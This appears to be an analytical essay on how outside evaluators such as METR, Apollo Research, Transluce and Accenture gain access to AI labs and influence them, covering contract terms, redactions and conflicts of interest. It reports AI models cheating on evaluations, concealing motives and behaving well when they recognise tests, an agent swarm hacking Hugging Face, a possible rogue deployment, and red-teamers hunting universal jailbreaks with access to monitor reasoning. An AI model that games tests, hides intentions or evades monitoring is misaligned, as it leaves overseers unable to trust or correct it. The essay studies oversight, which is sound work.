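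METR considered none of these numbers robust. Without a reliable measurement of its own, it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the lab it was assessing. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

METR published this on 26 June, when GPT-5.6 Sol had not yet been deployed, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. OpenAI later released the model. This did not overrule METR, because METR's conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to wait, but OpenAI evidently did not need a usable measurement from METR to go ahead. OpenAI had also found much of the misbehaviour itself. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI employees' real work, OpenAI's researchers saw the model do something a reasonable user would strongly object to.

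Better evidence of influence comes from four private red-teaming organisations, which OpenAI does not name. From 3 June 2026, they spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on many different forbidden requests. OpenAI let them read its safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how its classifiers labelled each message, which would help them find weak points faster than a real attacker could. OpenAI says it used their findings to improve its safeguards throughout the testing and had mitigated every finding by launch.

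This is probably a real case of outsiders changing a safeguard, although OpenAI has not published the individual findings or the dates of its fixes. It is harder to tell how many of the weaknesses OpenAI would have found alone. Its own automated search, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours, found a jailbreak that succeeded 10 per cent of the time, and further patches cut this to zero. Still, OpenAI keeps hiring outside red-teamers for its launches, so it presumably thinks they find things its own search misses. It also has good commercial reasons to fix what they find, since an unpatched jailbreak can harm OpenAI as well as others.

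OpenAI also counts expert opinion as an outside input to its release decisions. It said in 2025 that, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it gave a panel of experts a model that answers any request and asked them to try their own biological scenarios. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI included the scores in its assessment of both releases, but it doesn't say that they changed what it did.

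### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. METR has checked several of these arguments against the evidence, some of it confidential. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) addressed the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model could automate scientific research. METR agreed each time that the risk was low, but it disputed much of the reasoning.

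| METR's review | Start of review | Issues METR dropped after revisions | Main dispute that remained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | 90 days after Opus 4's release | The list fell from 6 significant and 17 minor issues to 3 and 9 | The model might hide bad motives without ever writing them down |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 6 days after release | 2 significant and 6 minor | The model may behave well in tests because it recognises them |
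| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | 29 days after release | 1 significant and 1 minor, in expectation of changes by Anthropic | A staff survey is too weak to show that the risk is very low |

The best-documented change came from the October 2025 review. Researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it intends to misbehave. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to leave it out and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

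METR describes the original claim, its own question and the correction that followed, which is strong evidence that an outsider changed a lab's report. METR may also have influenced the steps Anthropic suggested for future models. It had proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind, and it called those steps promising.

The May 2026 review led to a smaller correction. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five people initially gave answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR pointed out that one of the five had never directly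 answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct the claim and to add the missing word "modest" to its description of the improvements.

Those changes would make the report more accurate without making its argument much stronger. The lowest answer employees could choose was a chance below 50 per cent, so an employee who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

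METR had to take some claims on trust. In 2025 it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to check Anthropic's written assurances by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by publication, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with the assurances. In 2026 it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. A reviewer in this position can notice when two answers conflict, as METR did with the missing survey response, but is unlikely to notice something that every answer leaves out.

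METR began each of the three reviews after the model's release, so none of them could have changed that release. They could still affect later models. In March 2026, for example, METR recommended that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 per cent of use to nearly all of it. If Anthropic did this and credited METR, that would be much better evidence of influence than a change of wording.

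Reviews like these also depend on someone at the lab asking for them. In his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

### Four companies in one report

METR got better terms for a study of several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. The report also drew on a three-week exercise in which a METR staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.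 METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what confidential information METR could use. But no company had the right to approve the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this arrangement "a meaningful improvement" on earlier ones, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

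Having four participants probably helped, because it weakened each company's threat to leave. METR could still have published this report about the other three, whereas a review of a single lab's model leaves nothing to publish if that lab pulls out.

METR lost much of this advantage, however, by letting any company leave silently before it had approved any confidential material. Outsiders can hold a refusal against a lab only if they know about it, and they can't tell whether a company missing from the report declined, dropped out or never received an invitation. METR also let companies redact or anonymise information about themselves, and mentioned this in the report only when it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions.

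METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR takes no money from any of them, so dependence on access alone can shape what an evaluator publishes.

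The better terms did not extend to pre-release testing either. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI's legal and communications teams again had to approve what METR published. METR's summary of the four-company report does not describe any participant changing a safeguard or release because of the report. So far, the report's clearest effect is on the terms of outside assessment, which may matter later if labs come to accept those terms as normal.

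### Labs testing each other

A lab could also get outside testing from a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a more formal arrangement. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes a legally binding agreement that the companies and their lawyers had discussed earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's commercially available models for vulnerabilities and dangers, and promised not to keep the other's data.

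*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. The article, on an investment website, relays a podcast's summary of the reporting. The idea may well return, since *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that same month that OpenAI was working on safety measures with both of its main competitors.

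If rival labs tested each other's models, safety vendors would lose bargaining power because labs would have a better alternative. In the earlier bargaining example, the vendor made 1.5 when the lab's alternative was worth 4. If a rival lab's testing raised that alternative to 6, the fee would fall from 4.5 to 3.5 and the vendor would make only 0.5. The vendor would also have less to trade for access or the right to publish. A rival lab could be a strong competitor because it has more computing power than any vendor and staff who build such models.

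The proposed deal would have done less damage than this suggests, because it excluded unreleased models, where vendors matter most. Labs also have reasons to prefer a vendor over a competitor to test them. Ehsan points out that a competitor with access to a model could learn where its safeguards fail, or use its outputs to train a cheaper imitation. A vendor that builds no frontier models has much less to gain from either.

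Ehsan also reports Elon Musk's warning that a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. Similarly, if Apollo warns a lab in writing not to deploy a model, and the lab deploys it and someone is harmed, the warning could become evidence in court. This gives an evaluator some power over a lab that has already asked for its opinion, but it also gives the lab a reason not to ask, or to insist that the answer stay confidential.

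### The cases nobody can publish

Almost all the evidence above comes from labs themselves or from evaluators who published with a lab's permission, so it is a poor guide to how often outside findings change anything. Suppose outsiders make 20 serious findings in a year and labs act on five. If the labs let evaluators publish all five of those but only five of the other 15, readers will see ten findings and conclude that labs act on half of them, when the true rate is a quarter.

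Labs could also underreport the effects of outside testing. A lab that postponed a release because of an outside finding might not disclose this, since doing so would reveal a flaw in its model and something about its schedule. Altered releases may therefore be more common than they appear, though there is no good way to estimate how much more common.

OpenAI's contract terms could keep a serious finding from becoming public. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish, and the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 define an unreleased model to include any version or snapshot that the public can't use. Some snapshots are never released. One excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Apollo's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 is public because Anthropic chose to publish it. If the warning had been about an early OpenAI model and Apollo had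 been bound by these terms, Apollo might not have been free to discuss it even after OpenAI released the finished model.

Labs do not seem to use these powers to remove ordinary criticism. METR says that neither Anthropic's review in 2025 nor OpenAI's in 2026 led it to change any conclusions. Anthropic had a general right to veto METR's March and May 2026 reviews but let METR publish both, including the one that called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The only redaction was in March, when METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6.

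But in all three reviews, and in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR agreed that the risk was low or that the model fell short of the lab's most dangerous category. Those conclusions may be correct, and METR gives its own reasons for them. They also mean nobody has yet seen whether a lab would use its veto if an evaluator concluded that a model already on sale was too dangerous. METR acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

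METR's 2026 agreements with Anthropic allowed METR to tell the public that it was conducting reviews while they were under way. This term would make a veto harder to hide, because if Anthropic had blocked a review from being published, people could have asked what had happened to it. An evaluator that can't get a full right to publish could at least ask for this term, since it doesn't hurt the lab unless the lab later suppresses the result.

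## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In embedded evaluation, staff from an outside organisation work inside a lab with access to its internal systems. This could fix two weaknesses of METR's and Apollo's earlier work. Evaluators present during training can raise a problem before the lab has a finished model to release, and those who can investigate for themselves depend less on the lab's summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up such programmes in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

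### How the pledges came about

In July 2026, a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling on labs to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and that a more capable swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's could have caused catastrophic damage.

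The first of Amodei's three proposed steps was for every lab to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed to taking this step at once. It was the only one Anthropic could take alone, because the other two need coordination across the industry and between governments.

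Amodei compared this with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor answers to a regulator, and the bank can't remove them. An evaluator such as METR, Amodei's example, has no regulator to back it. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent, but "ongoing" is a weaker word, and a lab could end ongoing access at any time unless a contract said otherwise.

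Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea" the same day and pledged that OpenAI would provide it too. About two weeks later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic also signed. One of the Accord's four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which suggests that no court would enforce them. This commitment also appears weaker than Altman's pledge, since a lab could presumably meet it by hiring one evaluator for a narrow test.

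OpenAI had by then published its own principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case. Labs would get time to fix problems before the findings were published and could request redactions.

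Delaying publication of a security flaw makes good sense, because publishing it early would help attackers. There is less reason to delay a finding that staff ignored their own safety case, because attackers can't exploit it and the delay mainly gives the lab time to prepare its response.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published at the end of September, argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the lab long before then, and many risks depend on the lab's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published the following day, warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack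 access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. METR has six staff there, with company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive information but can't veto METR's conclusions.

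METR had worked under much weaker terms six weeks earlier. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for ten working days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR did this work unpaid, so taking no money from a lab doesn't guarantee an evaluator control over what it publishes.

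The first results of the deeper access came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR published its 2025 review, it had interviewed only one employee. The new work began a month before Amodei's essay, so the pledge seems to have extended a relationship that was already getting closer.

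METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

This finding was important, but it was an easy test of Anthropic's willingness to let METR publish, because Amodei had already said publicly that AI was speeding up AI research and had used this to argue for slowing down. A finding that contradicted the company's public position would have been a better test.

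METR came closer to that in a second document it published the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in question, as of 15 July, was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement was only partial, but METR was able to publish it, even though a dispute about whether a lab has crossed its own threshold is much more awkward for the lab than one over wording.

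### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both documents, and it redacted the first heavily. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

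That reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a lab doubled its rate of progress would help its competitors, and anyone worried about a race between labs has reason to want it kept secret. But the redactions also keep outsiders from checking the most important parts of the argument.

A lab that can't veto an evaluator's conclusion can still weaken it by redacting the evidence. Suppose six of an evaluator's ten pieces of evidence suggest a serious risk. If the lab removes five of those six as confidential, readers see one piece of evidence for the conclusion and four against it, so the conclusion looks badly supported. There is no sign that Anthropic did this to METR, and Anthropic broadly agrees with the report's conclusions. But readers can't see what was removed, so they have to rely on METR to tell them whether this happened.

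As a partial remedy, METR negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. With these rights, the evaluator in the example above could tell readers that five of its ten pieces of evidence were missing and that its conclusion relied on them. METR presents these rights as part of its general approach to transparency, published on 14 October. If it insists on the same rights everywhere, readers will know roughly what terms it worked under without seeing each contract.

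On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

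Anthropic has therefore given METR information that it won't give to a committee of elected politicians. This makes METR more important, but also means almost nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether METR got the answer right. Anthropic could have offered to show the evidence in confidence to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with it on model safety. The institute could then have told the committee whether METR's reading was reasonable without revealing trade secrets.

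The letter is also weak evidence about influence. White calls METR's findings serious and mentions voluntary steps Anthropic has begun to take, but links those steps to Amodei's proposals and the general speed of progress. Amodei proposed the first of the steps before METR had finished its assessment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, calls for laws based on five principles, one of which is embedded evaluators. If such a law passed, METR or its successors would no longer depend on Anthropic's goodwill for access.

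### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's other arrangement raises the problem of payment more directly. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Staff from Accenture's Faculty unit are to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's newest models by attacking them, assess the models' alignment and test their safeguards. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

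That averages at least $200 million a year from each company, compared with the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised in six months. Accenture could presumably supply far more staff than METR, which matters if a lab's systems are changing too quickly for six people to follow.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, so it has other business with Anthropic to protect. In the simple model of when an evaluator reports bad news, both the evaluation contract and this other business count towards the lab's value as a client. If Accenture published a harsh finding, it might lose the evaluation work, damage its other dealings with Anthropic, and worry the clients for whom it uses Claude.

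Accenture's size reduces this problem in two ways. Even $200 million is a small share of its revenue, and like the large audit firms DeAngelo describes, it has many other clients to lose. Unlike METR, Accenture is also a big customer of Anthropic, so Anthropic has a commercial reason not to treat it badly. But Accenture's shareholders may prefer to use that bargaining power to get a better price on Claude. The evaluators also work in one unit, which may depend on Anthropic far more than Accenture as a whole does.

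When Anthropic announced the deal, it said the money should instead come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet. This is a reasonable excuse for paying an evaluator in 2026, but it will be weaker if Anthropic is still paying Accenture directly in 2030, since Anthropic and its competitors could create a pooled fund themselves.

The deal also fits badly with the standard Anthropic published a month later, which says that independent evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably doesn't depend on Anthropic for its survival, but Anthropic pays it, and it uses Anthropic's product on a very large scale. METR easily meets the financial part of the standard but does less well on the operational part, because it can't do the work without Anthropic's systems.

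Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Having several evaluators with different funders could provide a check on each of them. If Accenture found no problem in an area where METR found a serious one, readers would want to know why, and that prospect might discourage Accenture from understating problems. But this would only work if both evaluators examined some of the same questions and could publish their findings.

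### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a separate task.

Apollo Research has the broadest arrangement. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four areas: training, safety evaluations, internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such behaviour. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

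METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two have also reached a preliminary agreement on an assessment of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. It expects to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

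Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use its interpretability tools to study OpenAI's models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its work gives outsiders little reason to trust them. OpenAI had also reportedly considered buying Goodfire, so it evidently values the company for more than independent findings.

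### The terms side by side

The full contracts are not public, and Accenture's terms are especially hard to compare with the others. In the table, "not known" marks terms that have not been publicly established. The table omits METR's work at OpenAI and Goodfire's work because too few of the terms are known.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
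| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | None, but free tokens | Anthropic pays | OpenAI's general policy is to offer payment | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Length | "Ongoing"; the first assessment took 11 weeks | Expected investment covers five years | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with internal tools and data | Newest models and safeguards; details not known | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected evaluations and records |
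| Lab approves staff | Not known | Not known | Not known | Yes |
| Lab's redaction right | Any non-public information | Not known | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Internal-only models | No specific limit known | Not known | Has access to unreleased models; limits on publication not known | Has access to at least one; can't publish results about it |
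| Employee statements | Held interviews; rules on use not known | Not known | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI has a confirmation process; exact terms not known |
| Appeal | Not known | Not known | OpenAI's pilot includes a dispute process | OpenAI executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The biggest difference between the labs is the access they give evaluators by default. METR's staff at Anthropic have something like an employee's access, so they can presumably follow up many questions without asking permission each time. Transluce has a list of things it may see and can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant those requests. An evaluator with a list can check the claims the lab has chosen to let it examine, but is unlikely to find a problem that nobody at the lab thought to mention.

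OpenAI can refuse Transluce's requests, but Transluce has a useful protection because it will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits of its work, and it describes this as an essential part of the agreement.

The terms have improved a lot since 2025, when testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Transluce now has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI can ask only for the removal of certain information. However, Transluce will be able to study at least one internal-only model without being allowed to tell the public what it finds. This restriction preserves one of the worst features of the old contracts. Labs use some of their most capable models internally before, or instead of, releasing them, and Apollo argued for embedding evaluators because some of the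 most severe risks arise during that internal use.

### METR's money and its ties

METR works in both programmes, so it matters a lot whether METR is independent. It refuses money from the labs and gifts from their employees, which would otherwise be an obvious loophole because many of those employees are now very rich. Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the acceleration report, and Bot Mutiny says METR used them mostly for data analysis.

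The labs have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Anthropic's standard excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company, which would stop them from profiting personally from a favourable report. OpenAI requires its assessors to disclose conflicts and observe cool-off periods, which usually limit how quickly someone can move between an assessor and the company it assesses. These periods matter in AI safety because evaluators and labs recruit from the same small group of people, and an evaluator who hopes to work at a lab has a reason to assess it leniently.

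SE Gyges criticised METR's independence in September 2026, citing its ties and labs' ability to revoke its access. The criticism about access is stronger because METR's donors can't stop Anthropic or OpenAI from ending an arrangement, and METR admits that its need for good relationships with labs shaped its four-company report.

The point about ties is harder to assess. People who understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them will often know people at the labs, and an evaluator with no such ties might be worse at the job. Ties could still make METR too trusting. The best evidence against this is that METR has disputed Anthropic's reasoning before, most recently over the early warning threshold, though it has not yet disputed Anthropic's overall judgement of risk.

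Working at two rival labs gives METR some protection. If Anthropic ended its access, METR's staff could spend more time at OpenAI, and its donors would probably keep paying them. Anthropic would also have to explain why it had removed the evaluator that its chief executive named in his essay. METR is therefore harder to drop than an evaluator with one contract and little public profile, although this doesn't help if both labs become less willing to host it at the same time.

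### Talking to employees

Critics of OpenAI's pilot have focused on the limits on what its assessors may see and whom they may talk to. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

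This restriction could do more damage than it appears to. Documents contain what a lab decided to write down, but employees can tell an evaluator which documents are out of date, which rules people ignore, and where to look next. Employees with concerns are also the least likely to talk to an evaluator if their employer has to know about the conversation first.

Two days after Brockman signed the Accord, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and the accusation reportedly involved sharing information with METR. All three dispute the accusation and say they don't believe they dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs.

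Koch gives more of their side. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face incident. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email, which she could still see because of an OpenAI IT error, and reported it within minutes. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch and the other two writers support AI whistleblowers and are strongly critical of OpenAI, so their account is not neutral. They say OpenAI repeated its accusation without providing further evidence, so outsiders have no good way to tell who is right.

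The dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, whichever side is right. If the three did break the rules, their colleagues know they can be fired for misjudging what they may tell an evaluator, and if the three didn't, following the rules protects employees less than it seemed to. A cautious employee would say less to an evaluator unless OpenAI promised clearly in writing that answering an embedded assessor's questions could not lead to dismissal.

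Apollo's terms on employee statements make this harder. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish what it learns from talking with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a good case for this rule, because employees can be mistaken and a report shouldn't present a casual remark as a fact about the company. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

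But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard. If only three people knew about a problem, OpenAI might easily work out who told Apollo. A better rule would let an independent person, such as a member of the board's oversight committee, check the statement without passing it to the employee's managers.

OpenAI has replied to some of these criticisms. It told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they mattered most for assessing key safety claims.

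Transluce, one of the assessors, also defends the pilot as a first step and says embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. This is a fair defence of a six-week trial, especially since neither lab had tried anything similar a year earlier, but it doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI promised more. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's earlier commitment. He also notes that OpenAI presented the pilot as a way of meeting the Accord without mentioning that commitment.

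Apollo's acceptance of these terms shows how weak an evaluator's position can be. In September it argued that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access, and in November it accepted much less from OpenAI, the lab behind 12 of its 16 listed assessments. Had Apollo refused, it would have learned nothing about OpenAI's training, and another evaluator might have taken its place. It seems to have judged that limited access, with the right to describe the limits, was better than none. That is probably correct for a first pilot, but it would be harder to defend if the same limits remained after several rounds.

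### What protects candour and what leaves the lab in control

The most valuable new term gives evaluators control over their own conclusions. METR at Anthropic and Transluce at OpenAI can no longer blame the lab's editing for a bland report, so a reassuring conclusion that turns out to be wrong will damage their own reputations.

The next most useful term is the right to disclose redactions and refused requests. A lab that behaves well loses very little by granting it, so a lab that rejected it would look suspicious. The right is only useful if someone reacts to the disclosure, as Byrne's committee did when it questioned Anthropic. If readers come to see redacting most of the key evidence as routine, labs will have little reason to redact less.

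Refusing payment also helps, but less than the attention it gets suggests. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff, decides what they may see and will help decide whether there is a second assessment. OpenAI can screen staff only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. But it could interpret "conflicts of interest" broadly enough to exclude a known critic, and outsiders might not hear about it.

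The timing of the next contract may put more pressure on Transluce than any clause in the current one. Its pilot should end in mid-January, and the fuller assessment is due in early 2027, so Transluce may be writing its findings about OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI for better access. The evaluator in the earlier example was in the same position. It stayed silent because speaking up would gain it 1 but carried a 50 per cent chance of losing a client worth 6. If both sides had signed the second contract before the first began, and this cut the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall from 3 to 0.6, which is less than the evaluator would gain by speaking up.

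Anthropic's arrangement with METR is better in this respect because it has no announced end date, but that doesn't guarantee it will continue. A fixed term of several years, which Anthropic could end only for a serious breach such as a leak, would protect METR far more than an arrangement described only as "ongoing". Anthropic has planned five years of investment with the evaluator it pays, so it can evidently plan that far ahead.

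OpenAI's appeal process could also matter. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. Those will presumably include anything Transluce learns about the internal-only model but can't discuss in public. The committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so it is no substitute for an outside regulator. But its members don't have to rely on executives to summarise a bad result, and if they ignored a clear warning, there would be a written record that they had received it.

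## Irregular, a testing vendor shared by several labs

Outside testing can cause harm. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' systems while taking hacking tests that the vendor Irregular had built. Irregular says it lost no customers as a result.

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, an Israeli company, in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. Irregular measures how much a model could help an attacker and how well the model withstands attack. SecurityWeek's *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* reports that the company is also building tools and scoring frameworks for AI security.

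Irregular raised $80 million from investors including Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures when it had "millions" in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). A source close to the deal put the company's value at $450 million, according to *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025), so investors were presumably betting on growth. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as labs Irregular works with. Irregular also has government clients, but its announcements feature the labs most prominently.

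In Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026), Nevo says that besides testing models, Irregular helps labs train them to be safer. A vendor that helped train a model and then tested it would partly be evaluating its own work, though safety training isn't the capability work that Hobbhahn warned could tempt evaluators.

### Which incidents involved Irregular

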